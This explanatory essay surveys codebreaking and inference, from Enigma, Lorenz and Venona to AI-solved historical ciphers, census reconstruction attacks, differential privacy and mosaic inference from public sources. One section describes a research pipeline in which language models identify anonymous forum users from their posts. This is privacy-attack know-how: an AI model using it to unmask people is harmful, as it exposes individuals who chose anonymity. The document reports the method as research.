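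Most replacements for RSA and elliptic curves are based on lattices, including NIST's standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. In late November 2026, after rumors that an AI had broken RSA, Anthropic published four papers on lattices by an internal research version of Claude. Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that one describes a quantum attack on both standards, while the other three support the security of lattice-based systems. A panel of cryptographers estimated that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations. Researchers quoted in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) said it would also require at least 2^1000 qubits, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

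The panel expects researchers to improve the attack, but does not know whether they could ever make it practical. When the papers appeared, no mathematicians outside the company had checked the proofs. A computer program had verified them, but only AI models had checked whether the statements it verified matched those in the papers.

Two days later, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said these posed no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not establish whether this referred to Anthropic's papers. No break of a widely used system is publicly known, but the companies and the government may know of weaknesses they have not described. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its new standards and urged organizations to adopt them faster.

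The hurry is partly because an attacker can store ciphertext now and decrypt it once the computation becomes feasible. The US National Security Agency says adversaries are already doing this, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. A message encrypted with a one-time pad would stay secret even then, if both copies of the pad were gone. For everything else, the panel recommends combining systems based on different mathematical problems, so that an attacker has to solve both. About 70% of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, usually paired with an older method.

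### Keys with too little randomness

These estimates assume that a key is as random as its length suggests. In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a popular version of the Linux operating system, removed code from its encryption software after a testing tool had flagged it. The deleted code had supplied nearly all the randomness for new keys. The remaining randomness came from the process number, which the system assigns to each running program and which had at most 32,768 possible values.

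For a given type of computer and key, the software could therefore produce only about 32,768 different keys, or 15 bits' worth, even if each key was 2,048 bits long. The keys looked normal, and the flaw went unnoticed for about 20 months, although the code was public. After Luciano Bello discovered it in 2008, anyone could generate all the common keys and try them one by one.

Researchers found other weak keys only by comparing keys with each other. For example, if 221 and 323 were miniature RSA keys, their largest common divisor, 17, would reveal that 221 = 13 × 17 and 323 = 17 × 19. Euclid's algorithm finds such a divisor in a fraction of a second even for numbers hundreds of digits long, although factoring either number alone may be infeasible. With good randomness, two keys would practically never share a prime, because there are more than 10^150 primes to choose from for a 1024-bit RSA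 key.

Two teams tested this in 2012 on millions of public keys collected from the internet. Arjen Lenstra and colleagues found that about two in every thousand RSA keys offered no security. Nadia Heninger and colleagues computed the private keys of 0.5% of the HTTPS servers they scanned. Many of these were routers, firewalls and other small devices that had created their keys soon after they were first switched on, before they had gathered enough unpredictable data. Two devices could start in the same state, pick the same first prime and then receive slightly different data before picking the second.

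## How real ciphers were broken

The famous codebreaking successes of the twentieth century relied on errors, as attacks on the weak Debian keys did. They also relied on thefts and operators' habits, though the reasoning that exploited them was often extraordinary.

### Enigma

The German armed forces' Enigma machine had a keyboard and a panel of lamps. Pressing a key sent a current through a plugboard, which swapped some pairs of letters, and then through three wired wheels called *rotors*. A reflector sent the current back through the rotors and the plugboard to a lamp, which showed the encrypted letter. At least one rotor turned with every key press, so the same letter could be encrypted differently each time.

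In late 1932 the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski set out to deduce the wiring of the Enigma machine's rotors from intercepted messages. Each German operator chose a three-letter key for his message and encrypted it twice, starting from a rotor position that all operators used that day. The first six letters of every message were therefore the same three letters encrypted twice, and Rejewski used this repetition to study the wiring.

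1. Let A to F stand for the letter swaps that the machine made at the first six key presses. If the first letter of an operator's key was k, the first letter of the message was A(k) and the fourth was D(k).
2. Enigma's swaps worked in both directions, so applying A to the first letter gives k again. Applying D to that gives the fourth letter.
3. About 80 messages from one day were enough to show the combined effect of A and D on the whole alphabet, without revealing anybody's key.
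4. Rejewski proved a theorem that left only a limited number of possibilities for A and D separately. He could choose among them because operators often picked lazy keys such as AAA.

He could then write an equation for each of the six key presses, reading from left to right:

$$A_i = S\,P^{i} N P^{-i}\, Q\, P^{i} N^{-1} P^{-i}\, S^{-1}, \qquad i = 1,\dots,6$$

Here A₁ to A₆ are the swaps A to F, S is the plugboard, N is the wiring of the right-hand rotor, and Q is everything behind it. P shifts the alphabet by one letter to account for the rotor's turning. Rejewski knew the left side of each equation but could not solve for all three unknowns, S, N and Q.

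Hans-Thilo Schmidt, an employee of the German cipher office, had sold documents to French intelligence, which passed them to Poland. The documents included the daily settings for September and October 1932, which gave Rejewski S. With only N and Q unknown, he could eliminate Q from the equations and solve for N. He still had to guess the order in which the wires ran from the keyboard to the rotors. The order used in the commercial Enigma led to contradictions, but alphabetical order worked. The two months fell in different quarters, and the Germans used a different right-hand rotor in each, so he recovered the wiring of two rotors.

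Rejewski later described a method that might have worked without Schmidt's documents, but it was slow and depended on luck, and he considered the documents decisive. The wiring stayed the same for years, so a few pages of stolen settings helped the Poles read messages long after those settings had expired.

### Cribs and the bombe

Codebreakers who knew the wiring still had to find the daily setting. By the start of the war, operators chose three rotors out of five and connected ten pairs of letters on the plugboard, which allowed about 1.6 × 10^20 settings, or 67 bits. The formula for unicity distance implies that a few dozen letters of ciphertext would normally determine the setting, so the barrier was now the computation needed to find it. In May 1940 the Germans stopped encrypting the message key twice, and the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park came to rely on cribs, or correctly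 guessed pieces of a message.

A crib is useful only if the codebreaker knows where in the message it belongs. Enigma's reflector made this easier, because it prevented any letter from encrypting to itself. Suppose a ciphertext contains KQTBXXEP and the codebreaker expects the German word WETTER ("weather"). The word could start at the first, second or third letter:

| Ciphertext | K | Q | T | B | X | X | E | P | Result |
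|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 1 | W | E | **T** | T | E | R | | | T would encrypt to T |
| Start at 2 | | W | E | T | T | E | R | | possible |
| Start at 3 | | | W | E | T | T | **E** | R | E would encrypt to E |

Longer cribs are easier to place. A wrong position for a crib of 25 letters survives this test only about 38% of the time.

The surviving position pairs E with T at the second letter of the crib, T with X at the fourth and E with X at the fifth. These pairs form a loop from E to T to X and back to E. Alan Turing designed an electromechanical machine, the *bombe*, that used such loops to test rotor positions when the plugboard settings were unknown.

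1. Assume a rotor position, and assume that the plugboard swaps E with G.
2. At the second letter of the crib, the rotors turn G into some other letter, say M. The result has to be T, so the plugboard must swap M with T.
3. At the fourth letter, the rotors turn M into, say, B. The plugboard must therefore swap B with X.
4. At the fifth letter, the rotors must turn B back into G. If they produce anything else, the assumption was wrong.

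The bombe tried all 26 possible partners of E at once. A wrong rotor position passes the test for about one partner by chance, so the codebreakers looked for cribs with several loops. Gordon Welchman added a circuit that used the fact that plugboard swaps are mutual, which exposed many more contradictions. The machines had to search about a million combinations of rotor order and position instead of 10^20 settings.

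The method took ingenious reasoning, but the cribs came from knowing how the Germans wrote their messages. Stations sent weather reports at fixed times in fixed phrases, and officers began messages with long formal titles. When Bletchley lacked a crib, the Royal Air Force sometimes laid mines in a particular map square so that the German navy would report them in words the codebreakers could predict.

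### The U-boat blackout of 1942

On February 1, 1942, the U-boats in the Atlantic began using an Enigma with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley could read almost none of their traffic for over ten months. It already knew the new rotor's wiring, because a U-boat operator had mistakenly used the rotor early and then resent the message correctly. But the existing bombes would have needed 26 times as long for each test. The German navy had also replaced the codebook that U-boats used to shorten their weather reports, which removed Bletchley's best source of cribs.

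On October 30, 1942, the destroyer HMS Petard and other British ships forced U-559 to the surface in the eastern Mediterranean. Anthony Fasson and Colin Grazier climbed into the sinking submarine and handed up books, including the new weather codebook, before they drowned. The codebook let Bletchley work out the text of U-boat weather reports and use it as cribs. The codebreakers then found that the U-boats sent these reports with the fourth rotor in a neutral position, which made the machine work like the old three-rotor one. The existing bombes could find most of the day's setting, leaving only 26 positions of the fourth rotor to try for other messages. Bletchley was reading the traffic again by mid-December.

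### Lorenz

The Lorenz machine, which nobody at Bletchley had seen, encrypted teleprinter messages between senior German headquarters. It combined the five on-off signals of each character with five signals of key, giving "off" where the two matched and "on" where they differed.

On August 30, 1941, an operator sent a message of about 4,000 characters, and the receiving station asked him to repeat it. He sent it again with the same machine settings but abbreviated some words, starting with the German for "message number". Combining the two ciphertexts canceled the key and left a mixture of the two texts. Two identical texts would have canceled as well, leaving a blank result, but the abbreviations shifted one copy against the other. When John Tiltman guessed a word in one text, he could therefore read a fragment of the other and use it to guess what came next in the first. After about ten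 days he had both texts and nearly 4,000 characters of key.

Two ordinary English texts together carry about 3 bits per letter, while their sum can carry up to 4.7, so a long enough sum usually determines both. Cryptiana (2026), Satoshi Tomokiyo's site on unsolved historical ciphers, reports a modern demonstration in which he encrypted one text using another as the key and challenged readers to recover 20 consecutive words. Within a week, Matthew Brown had recovered many more by trying long dictionary words and extending the resulting fragments by hand.

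Bill Tutte, a young mathematician, had to deduce the machine from Tiltman's key. He wrote the first of the five signals in rows and looked for a row length at which patterns lined up. The Germans' messages began with twelve letters that indicated the settings. Eleven of these came from a set of 25 letters and the last from a set of 23, so Tutte tried rows of 25 × 23, or 575. He noticed repeats along the diagonals, which pointed to 574 instead. Since 574 is 14 × 41, he then tried 41 and found even more repeats, so one of the machine's wheels evidently had 41 positions.

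The repeats were imperfect, and Tutte inferred that a second wheel, which sometimes stood still, was adding its own pattern. His colleagues extended the analysis to the other four signals. By January 1942 they had described all twelve wheels, including two that controlled the stopping. They first saw a Lorenz machine in 1945, as the war in Europe was ending.

This break relied on reasoning more than the other wartime breaks described here. It still began with the operator's error, because nobody knew how to separate the key from a single message. Yet a single message probably contained enough information to determine the wheel patterns for someone who knew the design. The wheels had 501 adjustable pins, so their patterns amounted to at most 501 bits, and the redundancy in a few hundred characters of German would normally be enough to determine them. Without the error, the computation would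 have been far beyond Bletchley. Once the codebreakers knew the wheel patterns, the Colossus computers could use statistics to find the wheel positions for individual long messages.

### Venona

Soviet diplomats and spies turned their messages into numbers with a codebook and then added digits from one-time pads. In early 1942 the makers of the pads printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages and bound them into different pads. Two unrelated messages could therefore be encrypted with the same key, and any such pair lost the perfect secrecy of a one-time pad.

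The US Army began studying this traffic in 1943, in a project later called Venona. Richard Hallock's team used punched-card machines to compare the beginnings of about 10,000 trade messages and found a few pairs that seemed to use the same key. Removing the pad left code numbers that each stood for an unknown word, phrase or letter. Meredith Gardner reconstructed much of the codebook from how these numbers recurred. In December 1946 he read a message from 1944 that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb.

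Even so, the Americans read only about 3,000 messages, most of them incompletely. They read parts of about half of the 1944 messages between the New York and Moscow offices of Soviet state security, but under 2% of those from 1945, when the duplicate pages were running out. Messages encrypted with pages that the Soviets used only once still cannot be read. The messages also referred to agents by cover names unrelated to their real names. Identifying the agents took clues about their travel, work and families, as well as FBI investigations, and many remain unidentified.

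### Midway

In spring 1942, US Navy codebreakers could read parts of the main Japanese naval code and learned that Japan was preparing a major attack on a place it called AF. Joseph Rochefort's team at Pearl Harbor believed AF was Midway, an island base northwest of Hawaii. Other designators starting with A had turned out to be American-held places in that region. Some analysts in Washington suspected other targets.

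Jasper Holmes, an officer working with the team, suggested a test. The navy used an undersea cable, which the Japanese could not intercept, to instruct Midway to radio an unencrypted report that its water distillation plant had broken down. The Americans soon decrypted a Japanese message saying that AF was short of fresh water.

AF was an arbitrary label, so further analysis of the name could not have settled what it meant. Rochefort's evidence came from how the Japanese used the label, and the planted report produced more such evidence. For someone who thought AF was as likely to be Midway as not, the answer provided one bit of information. It also helped Admiral Nimitz commit his three available carriers to an ambush in which Japan lost four carriers.

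### Kryptos

*Kryptos* is a copper sculpture by Jim Sanborn that has stood at CIA headquarters since 1990. It carries four encrypted passages, and codebreakers had solved three of them by 1999. The first two use Vigenère ciphers, which shift each letter by an amount that depends on a keyword. The third had the same letter frequencies as ordinary English. Scientific American explains that this suggested Sanborn had only rearranged the letters.

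The fourth passage, K4, has 97 letters. Sanborn has revealed that it contains the words BERLIN CLOCK and EAST NORTHEAST, which account for 24 of those letters. By the formula for unicity distance, 97 letters of English can determine a key of about 310 bits, far longer than any keyword. But the formula applies only if the solver knows the method, and K4's solver must also search among all the methods that Sanborn and the cryptographer Ed Scheidt might have devised. Il Post's *Ora è una società di criptovalute a custodire la soluzione* (2026) also notes that the sculpture's text includes deliberate errors.

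In September 2025 the writers Jarett Kobek and Richard Byrne recovered the text of K4 without breaking the cipher. According to Scientific American's *A Solution to the CIA’s Kryptos Code Is Found after 35 Years*, they learned from an auction listing that the Smithsonian held some of Sanborn's papers. Byrne photographed the papers, and Kobek spotted taped-together scraps of the original text. Sanborn, who had donated them by mistake, confirmed the find. The Smithsonian then sealed the files for 50 years at his request.

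According to RR Auction's *Kryptos K4*, the two men discovered K4 but did not solve it. RR Auction had a financial interest in this claim, since it was about to sell Sanborn's solution and warned the men against publishing theirs. But the finders agree, and Kobek said there was "no way on earth that this is a cryptographic solve". They had the words but not the method, and they needed Sanborn's published clues to put the scraps in order. Elonka Dunin, who helps run a large group of Kryptos enthusiasts, also insists that a solver has to show the method. This is sensible because a sufficiently elaborate method could turn the 97 letters into almost any text.

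The investment firm Paradigm bought the solution for nearly a million dollars. In June 2026 it opened a website where anyone can submit an answer for a dollar. Paradigm says it has never seen the answer. Sanborn typed the text into a computer that kept only a hash of it, which the site compares with the hash of each submission. Paradigm's *Project Kryptos* reports a surge in attempts with AI, none of them successful so far.

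### AI and the backlog of historical ciphers

AI models have done much better on old diplomatic and military letters, but only recently. In February 2026, Cryptiana described a simple cipher from a Japanese television series that hides a word in the prime factors of a large number. The number factors into 2^5 × 3^14 × 5^9 × 7^7 × 11^13 × 13^1, and the exponents stand for E, N, I, G, M and A. An AI failed to solve it. By October, Tomokiyo had told the news agency AFP that people using AI had cracked most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*. Most of the solvers used models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

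One of the ciphers was an 1809 letter to Marshal Marmont, who commanded isolated French troops on the Adriatic coast. Carter Church, an AI engineer with no codebreaking experience, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a blurry scan of it from a 1969 French army journal. The message contains about 1,300 signs, using 155 different symbols. Common letters of the alphabet have several symbols each, which hides their frequency, and some symbols stand for whole words.

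While searching the web, Astra found a table by the historian Daniel Tant that gave the meaning of 33 signs. Nobody had connected it with this letter, possibly because Tant's title named a General Grammont instead of Marmont. The 33 signs covered about a third of the text, according to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*.

For the other signs, Astra wrote a program that used *simulated annealing*, a relative of *hill climbing*. HowStuffWorks' *Why Historical Cryptologists Need to Be 'Part Mozart, Part Accountant'* describes how three codebreakers used hill climbing to read the letters of Mary, Queen of Scots. A hill-climbing program assigns letters to the signs at random, scores how readable the result is, and keeps changes that improve the score. Simulated annealing also accepts a worse result sometimes, so the search does not get stuck on a mediocre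 solution.

The whole run took six hours of computing, but Geo News' *Napoleon's secret letter remained unsolved for 217 years* (2026) reports that Church also worked on the project over several evenings. Church thinks specialists could have solved the letter easily if they had found the time.

Several pieces of evidence support the solution. If each sign stood for one letter, the key would have at most about 730 bits, and about 230 signs of text would normally be enough to determine it. The letter has more than five times that many. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* reports that five signs remain ambiguous because each appears only once. Tomokiyo reviewed the solution and marked the cipher as solved, and Church published a script that regenerates the reading from the ciphertext. The text also matches Napoleon's surviving order to his stepson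 Eugène, who had the letter sent, although much of the order was already in print and Astra could have drawn on it, which weakens this evidence. The match also means that historians learned little new from the letter.

Other recent solutions also used outside information. Astra apparently decrypted a German radio message from November 27, 1918, using a key that historians already knew but had dated to December. Williams (2026) explains in *World War I Coded Message Appears Cracked, Finally* that the message describes the movements of a British ship near Sevastopol, which fits the recorded position of HMS Canterbury. Haunhorst (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Cracked a Nazi Enigma Message in 10 Hours* that a developer also used the model to break a wartime Enigma message. The machine's wiring has been public for decades, so breaking such messages mostly requires computing.

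Benedek Láng, in *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology*, proposes classifying ciphers by whether anyone can confirm a solution, instead of by how they work. A solution to a long letter in a fixed alphabet of signs is easy to confirm, while a short text with an unknown method may fit several readings. The Cyphral Distich, a puzzle Sir Thomas Urquhart published in the 1650s, has only 64 numbers. Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, says Anthropic's model appears to have solved it within a day. Because the text is so short, the solution's credibility depends on how simple and natural its rule is.

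Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because there is less relevant data. An 1808 letter from the American diplomat John Armstrong to James Madison shows the difficulty. Researchers rebuilt a key from decoded material that came with other letters between the two men, but this letter uses a different code (Cryptiana, 2025). If a code number stands for a whole word and appears only once, the letter itself may contain almost no evidence of which word it is. In April 2026, Cryptiana asked readers to check whether any of Emperor Charles V's known ciphers matched three unsolved ones in his correspondence.

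Finding a related document can help break a cipher when analysis of the ciphertext alone cannot. A 1574 letter from Charles de Danzay, the French ambassador to Denmark, contained one encrypted paragraph that may have been too short to solve analytically. Cryptiana reports that Sergey Ryabov reconstructed the cipher after finding a 1578 letter from Danzay with the decrypted text written in the margin.

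## Piecing secrets together from public fragments

Danzay's encrypted paragraph became readable when Ryabov connected it with a second letter. Combining sources can also reveal facts that were never encrypted. *Mosaic inference* means deriving a protected fact from fragments that are each public or harmless. The fragments can't reveal more than they jointly contain, but they often contain much more than the people who released them expected.

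### Thirty-three bits

About 8.3 billion people are alive, so singling out one of them takes just under 33 bits of information. The digital rights group EFF explains that a fact true of a fraction p of all people supplies −log₂ p bits. A person's sex supplies about 1 bit, and their birthday, without the year, about 8.5. The bits from independent facts add up.

A fact adds less information when it is related to facts already known. Learning someone's star sign normally adds 3.6 bits, but it adds nothing if you already know their birthday. If you know only that their birthday is in December, learning that they are a Capricorn adds 1.6 bits.

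In *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, Cook adds up the information in three facts that Americans often put on forms. A ZIP code supplies 13.8 bits on average, sex 1 bit, and a full date of birth 14.9 bits. The total is 29.7 bits, more than the 28.3 needed to pick one person out of about 340 million Americans.

The chance that sex, birth date and ZIP code together identify one person varies widely with the ZIP code's population. Suppose a ZIP code has 10,000 residents whose birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years. There are 2 × 80 × 365 = 58,400 combinations of sex and birth date, so a resident shares theirs with 0.17 other people on average and has an 84% chance of being the only one with that combination. In a ZIP code with 50,000 residents, that chance falls to 42%.

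*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) gives the best-known estimate for the whole United States. Using the 1990 census, it calculated that the combination of ZIP code, gender and full date of birth was likely to be unique for 87% of the population. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, found only 61% for the same year and 63% for 2000. He could not explain the difference because he lacked details of Sweeney's method. His own method is fully documented, so his figure is safer to use. With only the year of birth instead of the full date, the share drops to 0.2%.

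To put a name to a unique but anonymous record, someone needs a second list that contains names and the same facts. Sweeney bought such a list for $20, the voter register of Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 54,805 names. She also had hospital records of state employees, from which the state had removed the names. The governor, William Weld, lived in Cambridge. Six voters on the register had his birth date, three of those were men, and only one lived in his ZIP code, so she could pick out his hospital record.

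Sweeney later tried the method on volunteers who had published their DNA without their names. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that about 579 of them had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex, and that she named 241 of these, or 42%.

### Rebuilding records from published totals

Published totals can also reveal facts about individuals. If a company publishes a department's payroll before and after one employee leaves, subtraction gives that person's salary. Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* points out that this kind of problem remains even if the owner has perfect control over who can see the data, because the statistics are meant for publication.

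In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors in the totals do not prevent this. Suppose a database holds one secret yes-or-no answer for each of n people. An attacker can ask how many people in any group answered yes, and the database's owner adds a small error to each reply.

1. The attacker asks about many random groups, then looks for a list of n answers that fits all the replies to within the size of the errors.
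2. Suppose n is 10,000 and a list is wrong about 1,000 people. In a random group, some of these mistakes cancel, but the total will still typically be off by about 16.
3. If the owner's errors are much smaller than 16, some of the replies will contradict this list.
4. After enough questions, every list that is wrong about many people has failed. Any list that survives is almost entirely correct.

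In general, the attack succeeds if the errors grow more slowly than √n, and it needs only slightly more than n questions. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes a textbook's summary that too many overly accurate answers inevitably destroy privacy.

The US Census Bureau tried such an attack on its own 2010 census, for which it had published more than 150 billion statistics. Many of these were for single blocks, some of which had only one resident. Before making the tables, the Bureau had swapped the records of some households between places, but it considered the records too sensitive to publish even after this swapping. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tried to rebuild the swapped records from 34 of the 180 published sets of tables.

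The easiest case was a block in Yankton, South Dakota, with one resident. One table showed that this person was white, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic. For larger blocks, each published number became an equation about the unknown records, and a program looked for a set of records that satisfied all the equations.

A second program calculated how much any two solutions could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fit the tables when ages were sorted into 38 groups, some of them several years wide. An attacker could run the same check without confidential data. When Abowd and colleagues left out two sets of tables, the number of people in such blocks fell to 83 million, so including those tables left only one possible solution for blocks housing another 14 million people.

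Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected to an earlier version of the test because a huge number of reconstructions fit the tables. One example is a group of 13 Black, non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 29 in Wyoming. The tables show how many of them lived in each block, but give their exact ages only for a larger area. He counts 308,880 ways to assign the ages to the men, which is 18.2 bits of uncertainty. He is right about exact ages, but his example doesn't refute the bureau's later claim of a single solution, which is about age groups.

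The rebuilt records had no names, so the researchers matched them by block, sex and age with commercial databases that included names. They checked whether the race and ethnicity they had inferred for each named person agreed with the census. The inferences were right only 41% of the time. Guessing the most common race and ethnicity in each block did better, at 46%. Critics had made the same point about the earlier results.

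Abowd and colleagues reply that such guesses succeed only for people who resemble their neighbors. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of residents are white, someone could guess a woman's race with great confidence even if she had never answered the census. Confidentiality should be judged by what the tables reveal about a person because they include that person's answers. Guessing the majority race and ethnicity would be wrong for all 3.4 million people who differed from the majority on their block and were the only ones there of their sex and age group. An attacker could still infer their race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy.

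*Escalation of Commitment* (2024), a critique of the bureau's work, still maintains that vulnerable people were protected, and calls the bureau's method of confirming its identifications a logical fallacy. Outsiders do lack a confidential file for checking the names. But the critique also notes that a few tables and simple arithmetic are enough to reconstruct most blocks, and where only one solution exists, household swapping is the main remaining protection.

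### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy*, which grew out of Dinur and Nissim's result, limits these attacks by adding random noise to the statistics. Let M be the procedure that turns a database into published results. For any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results, it requires that

$$P\left(M(D) \in S\right) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P\left(M(D') \in S\right)$$

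A smaller ε means stronger protection. If ε is 1, changing one person's answer can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely. An attacker who starts out thinking two answers equally likely can therefore become at most 73% sure of either. For a simple count, adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε provides this protection. That much noise hardly matters in a count of three million people, but it can make a count of three useless.

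The values of ε add up as the owner publishes more results. Ten results with an ε of 1 each could make the same attacker 99.995% sure. To limit the total, the owner has to answer fewer questions or add more noise to each answer. Differential privacy also does not prevent guesses based on facts about whole populations, such as the one about the woman in Lincoln County.

The bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census. Abowd and colleagues report that it defeats their attack and keeps the tables accurate enough for drawing electoral districts. But the formal guarantee is weak, because the bureau set the total ε for the redistricting tables about people at 17.14, which allows a ratio of about 28 million instead of 2.72. Most of the evidence that the system protects people comes from tests like this one, which the bureau ran itself.

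### Identifying people from their online posts

Online posts lack the fixed columns that let a computer easily compare voter lists and census tables, so working out who wrote the posts used to take a skilled investigator hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested whether language models could do this work.

The researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarized each user's posts and removed names, links and account names. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, so 90% of the names it gave were right. It declined to answer for nearly all the others. Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

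The researchers also tried the agent on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published with some details removed. They believe the agent identified nine of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, but they could not confirm this.

For larger experiments, they replaced the agent with a method in four stages.

1. *Extract*: a model reads a user's posts and summarizes anything that could help identify them, such as jobs, places and interests.
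2. *Search*: another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers. The program keeps the closest candidates, 100 in the main experiment.
3. *Reason*: a model picks the likeliest candidate or rejects them all, and a more capable model then examines the chosen pair.
4. *Calibrate*: the method gives each match a confidence score, and the attacker accepts only matches above a chosen score.

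In the main experiment, the method had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. With the score cutoff set so that 99% of accepted matches were correct, it found 45.1% of the accounts. An older technique, first used to match anonymous Netflix ratings with public film reviews, found 0.1%. The search stage without the reasoning stage found 4.4%.

Singling out one of 89,000 accounts takes only 16.4 bits of information, which a few ordinary details can supply. To measure how such details add up, researchers in another experiment took Reddit users who discussed films, split each user's posts into two profiles, and tried to match them. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users whose profiles shared one film and 48.1% of those whose profiles shared ten or more.

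The people in the main experiments were probably easier to identify than most, because they had chosen to link their accounts to their real names and so may have been careless about other details too. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate the share of users they found, but they expect the rate of wrong guesses to be similar elsewhere. That seems optimistic, because every LinkedIn profile in the main experiment had a matching account, and any match for a person without an account is wrong. Using Reddit profiles, the researchers estimated that a version of their method could still find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision even if only one profile in 10,000 had a match.

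They report that the main change is in cost. The models relied on clues that were already in the posts and that a skilled investigator would notice. Few people are worth hours of an investigator's time, but the models cost a few dollars per person, so someone could use them to investigate every member of a forum.

### Military secrets from open sources

In 1954 Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, wanted to know which material fueled the new hydrogen bomb. His colleagues who knew would not tell him, so he found out which companies produced the likely materials and compared their share prices. The shares of the Lithium Corporation of America had risen far more than the others, so he correctly concluded that the fuel was lithium. He circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks", which RAND withdrew and destroyed within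 days. Joseph Newhard repeated the analysis in 2014 and found that the lithium company's shares had gained 461% during 1954.

General scientific knowledge had already narrowed the possible materials to a few, so only two or three bits of information had to come from the share prices. The prices reflected the government's choice of material because it affected a company's business and some investors had noticed.

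A few years earlier, Sherman Kent, a historian working for the CIA, had asked a group of Yale historians to describe the US armed forces using only public sources. According to Robin Winks's *Cloak and Gown* (1987), they spent a summer producing several hundred pages on the country's divisions, warships and aircraft. Kent estimated that the report was about 90% accurate, and the CIA classified it.

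In the Nth Country Experiment, which ran from 1964 to 1967, a US nuclear weapons laboratory asked a few physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive from unclassified literature. The laboratory's experts judged the resulting design credible. This does not mean that unclassified literature is enough to make a bomb, because the physicists could describe an experiment and have the laboratory estimate its outcome, and they did not have to obtain materials or build anything.

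Technical secrets are usually easier to piece together than deployments or plans, because a designer can derive much of what the published record leaves out. The Yale historians could not fill gaps this way. They could describe the American forces because the United States published so much about them, and a similar group would have found far less about the Soviet forces in a Moscow library. They also could not tell which tenth of their report was wrong, and the report started to go out of date as soon as units moved.

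Plans are even harder to piece together. An army's preparations may show that it is getting ready to attack, but if its commanders have just chosen the date and told nobody, no published fragment can reflect their choice. Even obvious preparations are consistent with several dates, and with a bluff.

### The mosaic doctrine in court

US agencies cite mosaic inference as a reason to withhold documents that look harmless. A federal appeals court reasoned in 1972, in a case about a former CIA officer's planned book, that a seemingly trivial item may mean a great deal to someone with a broader view. In 2003 another appeals court let the government withhold the names of people it had detained after the September 11 attacks, accepting that a complete list could help terrorists work out how the investigation was proceeding.

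The legal scholar David Pozen criticized this use of the doctrine in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). He accepts that adversaries combine fragments, but he objects that almost any document could be part of some mosaic, so such claims are nearly impossible to refute, especially when judges don't ask for details. He wants courts to examine them more closely.

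An agency could make its claim testable by telling the judge, in private if necessary, which fact it wants to protect, which other fragments an adversary probably has, and how many possibilities the document would eliminate. Cheap language models make the agencies' worry more realistic, because an adversary can now compare far more documents. Agencies and judges can also use these models to test the claim, by having one try to derive the protected fact with and without the document.

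### Where the method breaks down

Combining fragments cannot reveal a fact if none of them depends on it, as with the number in the clerk's drawer. For the same reason, the cover names in the Venona messages could not by themselves identify the agents.

Someone may also have planted the fragments. In spring 1944, the British press and radio carried football results and wedding announcements for soldiers of a fictitious Fourth Army in Scotland, as part of a plan to make Germany expect an invasion of Norway. A reader who counts such reports as independent evidence becomes more confident of the wrong answer with each one, although they all come from the same office.

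Sometimes the fragments are genuine but have several possible explanations. In the weeks before the Allied landings in France, five secret code words for the operation, including Omaha, Utah and Overlord, appeared as answers in the *Daily Telegraph* crossword. British counterintelligence officers questioned the compiler, a headmaster named Leonard Dawe, and found no evidence of spying. The words might have appeared by coincidence, but a former pupil said decades later that he had learned them from soldiers and put them into crossword grids for Dawe.

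The risk of coincidence grows with the size of the search. Someone who checks 1,000 unrelated people against a 10-bit clue should expect about one false match. Checking a million people against the same clue should produce about a thousand.

### A breach of an open-source intelligence system

In November 2026 it emerged that hackers had broken into a system that US intelligence agencies use to analyze public information. The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence discovered the breach, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media*. The system was unclassified, and officials said the hackers had not reached classified systems. Volz, Pager and Barnes note in *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* that such systems can also hold data from commercial vendors, which may be highly revealing when combined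 with other data.

Much of the material was available to anyone, so the more valuable secret may have been what the analysts were looking for. Defence24's *CIA and ODNI intelligence systems hacked* (2026) points out that search histories, saved queries and notes, if the system kept them, could show what the analysts were tracking. A cybersecurity adviser quoted by IBTimes UK says the analysts' searches could also reveal the agencies' blind spots.

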